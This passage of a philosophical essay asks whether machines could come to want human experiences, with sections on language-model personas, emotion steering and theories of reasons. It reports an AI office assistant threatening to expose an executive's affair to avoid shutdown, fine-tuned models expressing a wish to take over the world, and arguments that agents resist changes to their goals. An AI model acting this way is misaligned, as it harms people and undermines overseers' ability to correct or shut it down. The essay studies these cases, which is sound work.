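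The agent's care for its partner, if care is the word, comes from one term in an equation. The equation matters only during training, when it shapes the network that chooses the agent's actions. Someone could delete it after training and the agent would go on carrying food to its partner. By then the care is spread through the same network that handles walking and eating, so it doesn't seem to be the sort of removable part that Bryson described.

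### Whose hunger it is

The evidence so far suggests that engineers can build at least simple versions of hunger, curiosity and concern for others, if a motive only has to steer what a system does. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2003) and Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke (2009) argued that such a machine still lacks something. They belong to the enactive school, which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive.

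In the worked example, one variable was labelled "food" and another "water". Swapping the labels would not change how the program runs, because they mean something only to the people reading them. On the enactive view, the whole drive likewise has meaning only for people. A robot has to keep a number near a target because its designer chose both, and if it fails, only the designer loses anything. An animal's needs are its own, on this view, because it will die unless it keeps acting to meet them.

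The point about labels is strongest against simulations. In a real robot, the number might measure the charge that drives its wheels. If that label were swapped with another, the robot might look for oil when its battery was low, and it would soon stop. Yoshida and Man wanted their agents to be vulnerable in this way, so that an agent that neglected itself would become less able to look after itself. In their third simulation, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move and depends on its partner to bring it food.

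Functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, would say that this is enough. Hunger is the state that arises when reserves run low, makes food matter more than other things and goes away after a meal. It doesn't matter who set the targets, since humans didn't choose theirs either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the targets and exponents in their equation as things that evolution could have adjusted. A want also doesn't belong to whoever put it there. A daughter's love of the violin is her own even if her father taught it to her so that she could support him in old age.

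On the enactive view, the origin of a need matters less than what happens when it goes unmet. A robot with a flat battery can work again once someone charges it, even a year later, but a starved animal can't be restarted, because its body exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself. Seth bases his doubts about machine consciousness on much the same fact. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that machines could never think as humans do, because a machine that maintained itself in this way would have what the robot lacks. Froese and Ziemke proposed that designers in their programme, enactive artificial intelligence, aim for systems that produce and maintain their own identity.

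Many human motives are hard to explain by bodily needs. A stamp collector doesn't need stamps to survive, and a hunger striker acts against her body's needs for a cause. A defender of the enactive view can reply that people care about stamps and causes only because they are creatures with something to lose. But that claim is about the whole creature rather than any particular motive, which makes it harder to test, since a machine with nothing to lose might collect stamps just as persistently.

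One possible test is to look for needs that the designer forgot. A robot with no variable for overheating will keep working until its circuits melt. Animals can have similar gaps, even though all their needs are their own. People can't sense carbon monoxide, for example, so someone in a room full of it may fall asleep and die without ever wanting to leave. Her need for clean air is her own in the enactive sense, since she dies without it, but it never becomes a motive because nothing in her registers the lack.

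The two sides may therefore be talking about different things. The enactive account seems right about what a need is, and the functionalist account about what a motive is. But the two sides still disagree about whether a state that makes a machine seek food can count as hunger if nothing is at stake for the machine.

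## Whether human motives could be learned from human data

Yoshida and Man had to write an equation to make their agents act on a partner's hunger. The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine had no such equation, but in February 2023 it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be alive and thought it would be happier as a human. Roose had encouraged it to describe a hidden dark side, so the conversation is poor evidence of what the chatbot wanted, if it wanted anything. But the chatbot had learned from human writing, which is full of human wishes, and the conversation suggests how a machine could come to express such wishes without its makers intending it.

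### Why a text predictor has to keep track of wants

The next word in a text often depends on what somebody wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. After only the first stage of training, the model completed a story in which Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference.

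Suppose such a story has reached the words "David's reference was" and the next word is "lukewarm". A model that doesn't take David's ambition into account might give that word a probability of 0.05, for a training penalty of about 3.0. One that does might give it 0.4, for a penalty of about 0.9. Human writing contains a vast number of such sentences, so training favours networks that can infer what the people in a text want, believe and feel. Marks and colleagues compare the result to an author who has to understand her characters. At this stage the network can continue either a miser's diary or a saint's.

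Developers then fine-tune the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think this mostly narrows down which character is speaking. They credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues in 2023.

A made-up example shows how the narrowing might work. Suppose the network starts by treating the Assistant as 90 per cent likely to be a careful programmer, 9 per cent likely to be a careless one and 1 per cent likely to be a malicious one. Developers then train it on a reply that adds a security hole to a user's program without mentioning it. A careful programmer might write such a reply once in a thousand times, a careless one once in fifty, and a malicious one half the time. After this single example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1 per cent to about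 65 per cent.

Something like this happens in practice. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. If the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, the wider change didn't occur. A careful programmer would also write it on request, so the examples no longer suggested a malicious character. In the same way, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. (Marks and colleagues think it would be somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning does nothing but select a character.)

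This complicates Hawkins's remark that a map has no motivations. A map of human writing has to include people with motivations, and fine-tuning makes the model reply as one such character, the Assistant. If developers also connect the model to an email account, the Assistant's wants, as the network represents them, can affect which emails it sends. Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, a chatbot already has a kind of connection between representing a want and acting on it, because the network produces the Assistant's words by predicting what someone with those wants would say.

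Turing thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, which assumes that the enjoyment would take effort to add. With a language model, the effort may instead go into removing it. The network can already write as someone who loves strawberries, and developers have to train it further to get an Assistant that says it has never tasted one. If the love of strawberries in such writing counts as a motive, premise 3 would be true only if every developer kept human motives out, which is much less likely than no developer bothering to put them in.

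### Three ways to take "I want"

A chatbot that says it wants to taste a strawberry may just be repeating what many people have written. It might produce that sentence the same way it produces "cream" after "strawberries and", without wanting anything.

It may instead be playing a role, which is how Shanahan and his colleagues saw it. An actor who says on stage that he is dying of thirst isn't thirsty, but he does more than repeat a common phrase. He will crawl towards the well and refuse to sell his last cup of water, because a thirsty man would.

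Or the chatbot may have a state that works as a desire. Such a state would make it choose options that lead to strawberries, look for another option when one is blocked, and give up something else to get them.

Rewording the question should help to distinguish repeated text, a role and a desire. If the chatbot is only repeating text, the wish may disappear when someone asks about it in an unusual way. If it is playing a role, the wish should survive rewording but disappear when the chatbot is told to play a man who detests fruit. A desire should also affect choices when nobody has mentioned it, and it should be reasonably consistent. A system that picks strawberries over cherries and cherries over plums should pick strawberries over plums, whichever the question lists first. Tests of this kind on language models have given mixed results, partly because small changes in wording can change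 the choice.

Calling something a role usually implies that there is an actor behind it with wants of his own. It isn't clear that a chatbot has one. Some people picture the network as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues looked for signs of it by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model treated the request as a line in a data file and filled in the file's Python version. They count this as evidence against a strong form of the shoggoth view, since the model showed no sign of its own goals once it stopped being the Assistant.

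If they are right, it means less to say that a chatbot is only acting. An actor's thirst on stage is unreal compared with the thirst he feels after the show, but the chatbot has no such thirst to compare. The character's wants would be the only ones there are, and the remaining question would be how far they behave like wants.

### Changing an emotion from the inside

A chatbot can describe a feeling without having anything that works like one, so researchers have looked inside models for states that track emotions. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a toy network with only two activations, joyful passages might average (4, 1) and angry ones (1, 3). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, −2), which is the direction from anger to joy. In a technique called steering, a researcher can add half of this to the activations for a neutral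 passage, say (2, 2), to get (3.5, 1), and see whether the model writes more cheerfully.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports steering nine models towards calm, hostility, happiness and desperation, and also away from calm. The smallest was GPT-2, a 2019 system with 124 million adjustable numbers. Every model moved in the expected direction, including the five that had not been trained as assistants. In one Qwen model, the shift towards hostility measured 549 before assistant training and 563 after it. So these models seem to get their representations of emotion from the writing they learn to predict, much as Marks and colleagues would expect.

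However, the figures measure how strongly the emotion registered inside the network, which we would expect to increase after someone adds the emotion. We also can't use them to tell which model has the strongest emotions, because their size depends largely on how each network spreads out its activations.

The model's writing is better evidence. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model between joy and anger, then showed its output to three raters who didn't know which way it had been steered. All three agreed that the tone had moved as intended. The model stayed fluent when steered towards joy, but produced mostly garbled profanity when steered towards anger. That is a poor match for human anger, which makes some people more articulate than usual, though the researchers may have steered too hard in that direction.

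In results like these, one adjustment changes the tone of everything that follows, which is hard to explain if a model's emotional language is just a collection of stock phrases. But the results don't show whether the model has a desire or is playing a role. A novelist's sense of her villain's rage also affects every line he speaks, though she may not be angry herself.

A motive should affect a system's actions as well as its tone. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seem to get worse at the same time. Güss and Dörner, who wanted emotion on the list of ingredients for a human-like learner, would expect something like this. But a bad position in the game could cause both the panic and the mistakes. To test whether panic causes the mistakes, researchers would need to steer the model towards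 panic when it was winning and check whether it started to lose.

### A biased guess about a coin

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that tested a model's preferences without asking about them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The Assistant was to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it came up tails. The message broke off just as the coin landed, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

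They repeated this with 50 versions of the message, pairing each of five tasks that Claude tends to choose with each of five that it tends to avoid, and swapping which task went with heads. Claude usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The network it was built from, which had been through only the first stage of training, typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

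This is odd behaviour for something that merely predicts text, because a coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant would like to do. It resembles wishful thinking, which Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, say AI systems will lack. In their view, a person's desires can override her logic, but an AI system makes a mistake because its training didn't cover the case. The coin message was unlike most of Claude's later training, in which it writes the Assistant's words and never the user's, but its mistakes leaned towards what the Assistant would have preferred.

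Claude may simply be steering away from dangerous text out of habit. Developers train it very hard not to help with mass poisoning, and the word "tails" leads to exactly that. When Marks and colleagues gave the model the first lines of a recipe for anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. If the other disliked tasks were also harmful, a strong habit of this kind could explain both results without any preference about how the dice land. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude usually picks over the other, would help distinguish the explanations.

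But even the duller explanation supports the sceptic's case less than it seems to. A state that makes a system avoid an outcome is a motive by the definition in section one, and this state also had an effect in a setting very different from the one the developers trained it in. It doesn't seem to have come from human writing alone, though, since the earlier network didn't have it.

Claude shows similar preferences when researchers let it choose between activities. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview about an assessment of Claude's welfare, describes a strong aversion to harmful tasks and a preference for helpful work. Most people are also averse to causing serious harm. Developers wanted Claude to have both preferences, so these results suggest that they can deliberately give a machine some recognisably human motives by rewarding a character that has them.

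### The sceptical case

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would say that a system like this has no preferences. They argue that human judgment depends on emotions and goals, many rooted in concerns such as the fear of death, while a language model only calculates how probable each next word is. Training with rewards teaches the model to behave as though it preferred some things to others, but in their view this only adjusts its statistical tendencies and creates nothing like a desire.

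Their best evidence is a case in which models behave differently from people. Models trained on human ratings said that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted that someone might torture a woman to prevent one. Torture is much worse than harassment, so concern for the woman can't explain the pattern. The models may have learned to react to the word "harass", which probably appeared more often than "torture" in the training examples about how to treat women. Wording affects people's choices too. For example, patients like an operation better when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. But hardly anyone who objected to harassing a woman would accept torturing her instead.

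The general argument is weaker than the example. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model has no motivations beyond the numbers in its activations, but someone could equally say that a person has no motivations beyond the firing of her neurons. What matters is whether the numbers or the neurons function as motives, and the fact that activations are numbers doesn't settle that.

Training could give a machine motives even though it only adjusts tendencies. Natural selection only changes how common different genes are, without aiming at anything, yet it produced animals that feel hungry because animals that looked for food when they were short of it left more offspring. A training process that only lowers a penalty could likewise produce something that works as a want, if having one helped to lower the penalty. Marks and colleagues point out that neural networks have learned to play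 chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could make a better case by comparing what evolution and training reward. A mouse that only appeared hungry would starve, whereas a language model that writes convincingly about hunger gets its full reward without finding any food.

This objection is strong for bodily motives. To predict a shipwrecked sailor's diary, a network has to treat mentions of food as more likely as the days go by and less likely after he catches a fish. The sailor in the text therefore has something like a drive, but a sentence about a fish is enough to satisfy it completely.

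This argument is weaker for social motives, because people often want words from each other. Someone who wants an apology may get only a sincere sentence or two, and a user can give a chatbot's character the same sentences. The person also cares whether the other person meant it. A character could care about that too, in the sense of asking again when an apology sounded false, which is much more than a network could do to get a fish. Language models may therefore be able to come closer to wanting approval than to wanting lunch.

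### Motives from the wrong characters

Human writing also includes characters that are not human, such as AIs. In one test that Marks and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. The researchers started the model's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". The network had to supply a secret goal for an AI character, and it used one that is well known from writing about the dangers of AI. There, making paperclips is a standard example of a goal that a badly designed machine might pursue. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

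In a more worrying experiment, recounted by Mumford, an AI system working as an office assistant had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair. It then learned that he intended to switch it off, and threatened to reveal the affair if he did. Part of its reasoning was that the company needed it, so perhaps, like Russell's coffee robot, it was protecting its ability to finish its work. It might also have picked up the fear of death from people, or have been following the plot of a thriller in which a computer discovers that the crew plan to disconnect it. The threat would look the same in all three cases.

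If a chatbot did pick up the fear of death, the fear would not fit its situation very well. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, writes that such systems have a deeply fragmented sense of time and a fractured form of selfhood. The same network can hold thousands of conversations at once, usually with no memory passing between them. A person who fears death knows roughly what she is afraid of, but a chatbot might have reason to fear the end of the conversation, its developers withdrawing the model, or an update that changes its personality, and human writing offers little guidance on which of these it should fear.

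Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories to the training text in which AI systems are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, because such characters seldom appear in fiction. There is some evidence that this would have an effect. Assistants behaved worse when the first stage of their training included more descriptions of badly behaved AI, and better when it included more descriptions of well-behaved AI. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

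What people write about machines can therefore become true of them, at least in small ways. Many stories feature robots that long to be human, and a network trained on them can draw on a familiar character who wants, for example, to taste a strawberry. Developers could make that character less influential by adding many stories about contented robots to the training data.

Human writing may also come to matter less. Marks and colleagues think that as developers do more training with rewards, models could acquire goals that belong to no character. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch between personalities until it found one that each user liked. The system as a whole would then be pursuing engagement even if none of its personalities cared about it. This kind of training grew substantially during 2025, and they hadn't noticed their theory becoming a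 worse guide to how assistants behave that year, but they find it plausible that it will.

### Why asking the model proves so little

If someone asked a chatbot whether it wants a body or a strawberry, its training would probably produce a fluent answer whether or not it was true, so the answer alone would not be good evidence of what the chatbot wants.

One influence on how a model describes itself is the people who wrote its training text. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Neither model had a body, but people who write about their ancestors or their clothes generally do. A model's statement that it wants strawberries could also come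 from learning to write as people do.

Developers also influence what a model says about its emotions. Marks and colleagues write that developers could train a model that expresses emotions to say it has none, or to show whichever emotions users like best. They could also give it a set reply saying that nobody is sure whether it has any. In each case, the model's answer mostly reflects what its developers decided. Leaving the emotional expressions alone wouldn't produce an honest answer either, because the model would probably copy the emotional language in its training text, including that of earlier chatbots.

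Training a model to deny having feelings may backfire. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network could learn to portray the Assistant as a character that believes it has feelings and lies about them.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an attempt to find out what underlies models' denials that they have experiences. Researchers told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own ongoing processing, and the models reliably described having experiences. Under comparison prompts, including one that introduced the idea of consciousness directly, they almost always denied having any. The researchers also asked a version of Llama whether it was conscious after adjusting internal features associated with deception and role play. According to AE Studio, the company behind the work, the model claimed to have experiences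 96 per cent of the time when those features were turned down and 16 per cent when they were turned up.

A chatbot that says it has no feelings is playing the Assistant, so turning down role play may weaken the Assistant and leave something closer to an ordinary author of the training text. Almost everyone who has written about their own experiences was conscious, so that author would claim to be conscious whether or not the machine was. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is being honest when it claims to be conscious and acting when it denies it. A test that asked about the taste of strawberries would have the same problem, because those writers could all taste food.

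People are unreliable about their own motives too, but when a woman says she is hungry, her low energy reserves are usually part of the reason she says it. To test whether a model's reports work similarly, researchers would have to change one of its internal states without mentioning the change, and see whether its reports change to match. They have begun to run such experiments. It would also help to look at what a model does when its wants conflict with its training. If developers had trained a model to say that it had no interest in strawberries, but it kept neglecting its work to move a robot arm towards a bowl of them, its behaviour would be better evidence of what it wanted than its answer.

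## What would give a machine a reason to want a human experience

A robot arm that kept straying towards the strawberries would be evidence that the machine wanted one, but not that it had a reason to. People often want things without good reason, such as another look at an old boyfriend's wedding photographs, and often don't want things they have good reason to want, such as a dental check-up. The claim that a machine that learns like a human would have no reason to want human experiences therefore depends on what gives anyone a reason to want anything.

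Suppose a machine has learned about the world much as a child does and has read everything people have written about strawberries. It has a mouthpart full of chemical sensors that it has never used, and a bowl of strawberries is within reach. The machine has no human motives, so it isn't hungry or tempted, but it might still have a reason to taste one. Strawberries might satisfy some drive it already has. It might be curious, want to understand people better, or have a duty to the people it works for to try one. The taste might also be worth having regardless of what the machine now wants.

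### Starting from what the machine already cares about

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning alone can't give someone a motive. She can work out that the last train leaves at ten, but she will hurry only if she wants to get home. Philosophers have named a theory of reasons after him, on which someone has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of her desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), scholars dispute whether Hume himself held it.

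The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought the simplest version of this theory was too crude. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle, but it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to. So a want doesn't supply a reason if it rests on a false belief. A person can also have reasons she hasn't noticed, because thinking can lead her from what she cares about now to something new.

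An internal reason, in Williams's sense, is one that an agent could reach by sound deliberation from what it already cares about. For Williams, what an agent cares about includes its desires, loyalties, long-term projects and habits of emotional reaction. Deliberation includes working out how to fit two things into one day, deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to start or stop wanting it.

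The most direct internal reason would be a drive the machine already has. A machine with a fuel cell that ran on sugar would have a reason to put strawberries in its tank, but a bag of sugar would work better, and neither would have to touch its taste sensors. To have a reason to *taste* a strawberry, the machine would need something like a liking for sweetness, which somebody would have had to build in. So only a machine that already has something close to a human motive would have this reason.

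Even a built-in drive may not give a machine a reason to want an experience. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and many philosophers deny that his disposition gives him any reason to turn radios on. An engineer could build a machine with the same kind of disposition to taste strawberries. Williams held that a reason requires some suitable motive, but he didn't hold that every motive supplies a reason, so he could agree that the machine had no reason to taste them.

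Williams mainly opposed the idea of external reasons, which someone would have even if nothing she cared about led to them. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that for the family to be right that Owen has a reason to enlist, he would have to be able to come to want to enlist by reasoning correctly. A speech that merely stirred him up wouldn't show that he had a reason all along. If the reasoning started from something Owen already cared about, the reason would be internal, and Williams saw no way for reasoning that started anywhere else to make him want to enlist. He called the suggestion that Owen is irrational "bluff".

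Section one made a similar point about a machine that could rewrite its own program but had no motive to start from. On Williams's view, if a machine can't get from anything it cares about to wanting to taste a strawberry, it has no reason to taste one and is making no mistake. That condition is hard to meet, though, because Williams thought there were no fixed boundaries between rational thought and inspiration. A machine that cared about how things work could find several reasons to taste a strawberry, even if one that cared only about calculating pi may have none.

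### Whether a strawberry is worth tasting anyway

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) argued that reasons come from facts that make things worth wanting, and never from desires. Suppose someone would rather have an hour of agony tomorrow than an hour of mild pain now, and careful thought wouldn't change her mind. If all her reasons depend on her present desires, the difference between agony and mild pain gives her no reason to choose the mild pain, which Parfit found unbelievable.

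Parfit also argued that desire-based theories of reasons were "built on sand", because they base our reasons on desires we have no reason to have. Hume had described a man who exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but who cannot say why he hates pain. On a desire-based theory, the man's hatred of pain gives him a reason to exercise, although he has no reason to hate pain.

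A comparison with belief supports Parfit's view. If the machine's camera shows that the bowl is empty, the machine has a reason to believe this, whatever it wants. If reasons for belief don't depend on desires, it may seem arbitrary to say that reasons for action do. Williams's defenders can reply that believing aims at truth, while acting aims at getting something the agent wants.

The two views differ if the machine would enjoy a strawberry but doesn't want one. On Parfit's view, the enjoyment would give it a reason to taste one now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a person is going to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to start learning it now, even if she doesn't care yet. Suppose the machine's makers plan to install a love of strawberries next June. Parfit would say it has a reason to plant some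 this autumn. Williams would say it has that reason only if it already cares how things will go for it next year, or could come to care by thinking about it.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that unexpected pleasures can show us reasons we had all along. A man whose wife drags him to the opera may find that he loves it, and conclude that he had a reason to go years ago. Hume's followers can reply that he always wanted pleasure and just didn't know where to find it. Human examples can't easily settle the matter, because nearly everyone wants pleasure in general. A machine that could enjoy things but had no desire for enjoyment would be a clearer test. If it seems to have been missing out before it tasted its first strawberry, that supports Parfit's view that reasons don't depend on desires, but people's intuitions about such cases differ sharply.

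Parfit thought that a sensation is pleasant because the person having it likes it, and that such likings are neither rational nor irrational, so someone who hates the taste of strawberries isn't overlooking anything. Even on his view, then, the pleasantness of the taste gives the machine a reason to want the strawberry only if it would feel something and like what it felt.

The philosopher David Sobel thinks that Parfit can't admit this and still say that no reasons come from desires. One person has more reason to eat chocolate ice cream and another to eat strawberry, and the difference seems to come from what they like. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) considered two accounts of pleasure. On the first, pleasure is a distinctive feeling, as pins and needles is. But then someone could have the feeling without caring for it, and it is hard to see why she should seek it out. On the second,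 a sensation is a pleasure only if the person wants it while she is having it, so a desire helps to supply the reason.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied that the reason comes from the whole experience, including the sensation and the desire for it, because the desire changes what the experience is like. Sobel responded by asking whether the person likes the changed experience. If she doesn't, it is again unclear why she should seek it, and if she must like it, then her liking still provides the reason.

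On either view, a machine indifferent to the taste would get no reason from its pleasantness. The two sides still disagree about whether something the machine would like only later can give it a reason now. Sobel thinks a desire-based theory could also count future desires, and such a theory would give Parfit's answer about planting strawberries.

Parfit's approach may offer more for friendship, which some philosophers think is worth having even apart from the enjoyment. If they are right, a machine that would never miss company could still have a reason to make a friend, but it might never act on that reason. Parfit described a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't come to care by thinking about it. He said she has a reason to stop, but his argument doesn't imply that she will. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about reasons and still predict that no machine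 will ever want a friend or a strawberry.

### Wanting the taste for the sake of something else

Parfit also imagined finding a power-hungry politician basking in the sun. The politician says he is doing it for enjoyment, which is baffling, because he never does anything for enjoyment. He then explains that his doctor has told him to relax, or his health will suffer and he will have less chance of gaining power. The machine could want to taste a strawberry in this indirect way, without any human motives, if tasting it helped with something the machine did care about.

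A machine might want a human experience because it would help the machine understand people. People seldom write down what they know about silk from touching it, or exactly how a taste changes as they chew. A machine that develops jams could probably predict customers' preferences better by comparing its own sensor readings with their comments on the same jam than by using reviews alone. This reason applies only if the machine cares about its work and its sensors respond to roughly what human tongues respond to.

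Wanting to make good predictions gives a machine a reason to taste things, but not a reason to want the feeling of tasting, because that reason applies whether or not the machine feels anything. A midwife who has never had a baby may know far more about labour than a woman who has had one. The midwife doesn't know how labour felt to that woman, but she can do her job without knowing it. The feeling itself would matter to a machine only if it wanted more than good predictions, such as to know what experiences are like for the people it serves.

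The machine might also have a duty to taste the strawberries. For example, somebody should check that they haven't gone off before a child eats them. Sensors are enough for that too. It is harder to think of a duty that requires a feeling, but one might arise if the machine looks after a widower who hates eating strawberries alone. If it eats them with him and says they are delicious, it is deceiving him unless it really enjoys them, and he might reasonably want a companion who does.

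On Williams's view, the widower's wish gives the machine a reason only if it cares about him, about honesty or about something else that would lead it to want the experience. Williams later suggested that blame can create a reason. A person who ignores a duty may still want other people's respect, so their blame gives her a reason to behave better. A machine that minded disapproval could acquire a reason to share the widower's strawberries in the same way. If it didn't mind, it would be like Owen Wingrave, and the manufacturer would be like the family who insist that he has a reason to join the army.

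Many philosophers think that if reasons depend on wants, duties are too easy to escape. Ordering a massacre seems wrong whatever one wants, and if there is always a reason not to do what is wrong, then at least one reason doesn't depend on wants. This argument might give a machine a reason not to poison the widower, but much more would be needed to show that it has a duty to enjoy his fruit.

### Mary and the missing taste

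Curiosity doesn't require the machine to care about people, but it is less clear what the machine would be curious about, since it has already read everything. The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced a scientist in a similar position, Mary, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). She has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision from black-and-white books and television lectures. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she then leaves the room, sees a red tomato and learns what it is like to see red. She already knew all the physical facts, so according to the argument, some facts about experience aren't physical.

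If this is right, no book contains all the facts about strawberries. A machine would then have a reason to taste a strawberry if it wanted to know every fact and would feel something when it tasted one.

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, but learns no new fact. Similarly, someone who has read every book about bicycles can learn to ride one without discovering any new truth about bicycles. If the same is true of taste, a machine that wanted only facts would have no reason to taste a strawberry, while one that wanted new abilities might.

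But a machine might not have to taste a strawberry to gain these abilities. Lewis accepted that someone could in principle gain them through brain surgery, without having had the experience. A machine might do it more easily, by copying settings from a similar machine that had already tasted one. It would then have a reason to want the abilities, but not necessarily to taste a strawberry.

Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough information about the physical nature of our world. If this is also true of taste, a machine that reasoned well enough could work out the taste of a strawberry from a sufficiently complete physical description, though it might still want to taste one to check its answer.

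Mary has seen black, white and grey all her life, so she knows what it is like to see something and can wonder how seeing red would compare. A machine with no felt experience would have nothing to compare the taste of a strawberry with.

### Wondering about bats

People are also curious about experiences much less familiar than colours. Many bats find insects by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that knowing the physical facts about this wouldn't tell us what it is like for the bat. People wonder what it is like even though they don't share the bat's motives, such as its hunger for insects. If they can do that, a machine could want to know about a human experience without sharing the motives that usually go with it.

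One objection is that curiosity is itself a human motive, so the machine would have to share at least that one. But a machine that learned as humans do would need some curiosity anyway, though it might be curious only about objects such as doors and pianos.

Curiosity about an event is also different from curiosity about a feeling. The robot that gets a reward for improving its predictions has a reason to bite into a strawberry, because it can't yet predict what its unused sensors will register. But nothing in this process is directed at what tasting the strawberry feels like. If the robot can already predict everything people say and do about strawberries, the feeling won't show up as a gap in its predictions.

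People who wonder about bats can at least think of the bat's experience as something like seeing or hearing, because they have experiences of their own. But visitors from another planet might tell us that long division gives them "brell", that brell isn't a sensation, an emotion or anything else we have, and that life would be empty without it. We could study what happened in their bodies when they reported it. We could even want it, in the sense of wanting whatever they were praising. But we couldn't imagine having it, and we would have only their word that it existed.

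A machine that had never felt anything could still want to have whatever people mean when they talk about the taste of strawberries, so wanting a feeling doesn't strictly require having felt something before. But this would be closer to wanting to know what is in a locked box than to wanting to taste a favourite food again. If the machine ate a strawberry and felt nothing, it might not realise that anything was missing, because it would have a complete set of sensor readings and no idea what else to look for.

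### Choosing what nobody can judge beforehand

A machine that could feel things would still have to decide whether to taste the strawberry before it knew what the taste was like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices like this in the usual way, by imagining how good each outcome would be for them and weighing it by how likely it is. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, can't imagine how it will taste to her, though the choice to try it matters little. Having a child is harder to judge because it can also change what the parent cares about, including the standards she uses to judge whether it was a good idea.

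One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you have done it too. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence, because becoming a vampire may have caused it. A machine has a similar reason to be cautious about human advice, because everyone who has praised strawberries or family life from experience was human, and being human may be why they liked them.

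The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that a person can estimate how likely she is to enjoy a new experience from whether similar people enjoyed it. Suppose 60 per cent of people with similar tastes enjoy durian and the rest hate it. If she values enjoying it at 10 and hating it at minus 5, trying it is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5), or 4, compared with 0 for not trying it. By this reasoning, she should try it even though she can't imagine the taste. Paul objects that someone who made a major decision this way would be replacing her own view of her future with statistics about other people.

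A machine deciding whether to taste a strawberry may have no relevant statistics to go on. Human ratings of strawberries come from animals that evolved to like sugar, and there may be no similar machines to ask. The machine might guess that it has a 1 per cent chance of loving the taste, a 1 per cent chance of hating it just as much, and a 98 per cent chance of not caring. Tasting a strawberry would then have an expected value of zero, or slightly less after counting the effort of cleaning its sensors.

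Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like. This reason is again curiosity, and it has an advantage over the machine's other possible reasons because curiosity doesn't require knowing what the taste will be like.

### The reason to stay the same

Eating one strawberry is unlikely to change a machine's goals, but acquiring a full set of human appetites could. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most rational machines would resist such changes. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent might be happy, but the original agent judges the change by what it cares about now, so it has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom made a similar point in the 2012 paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals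 if it still has them in the future.

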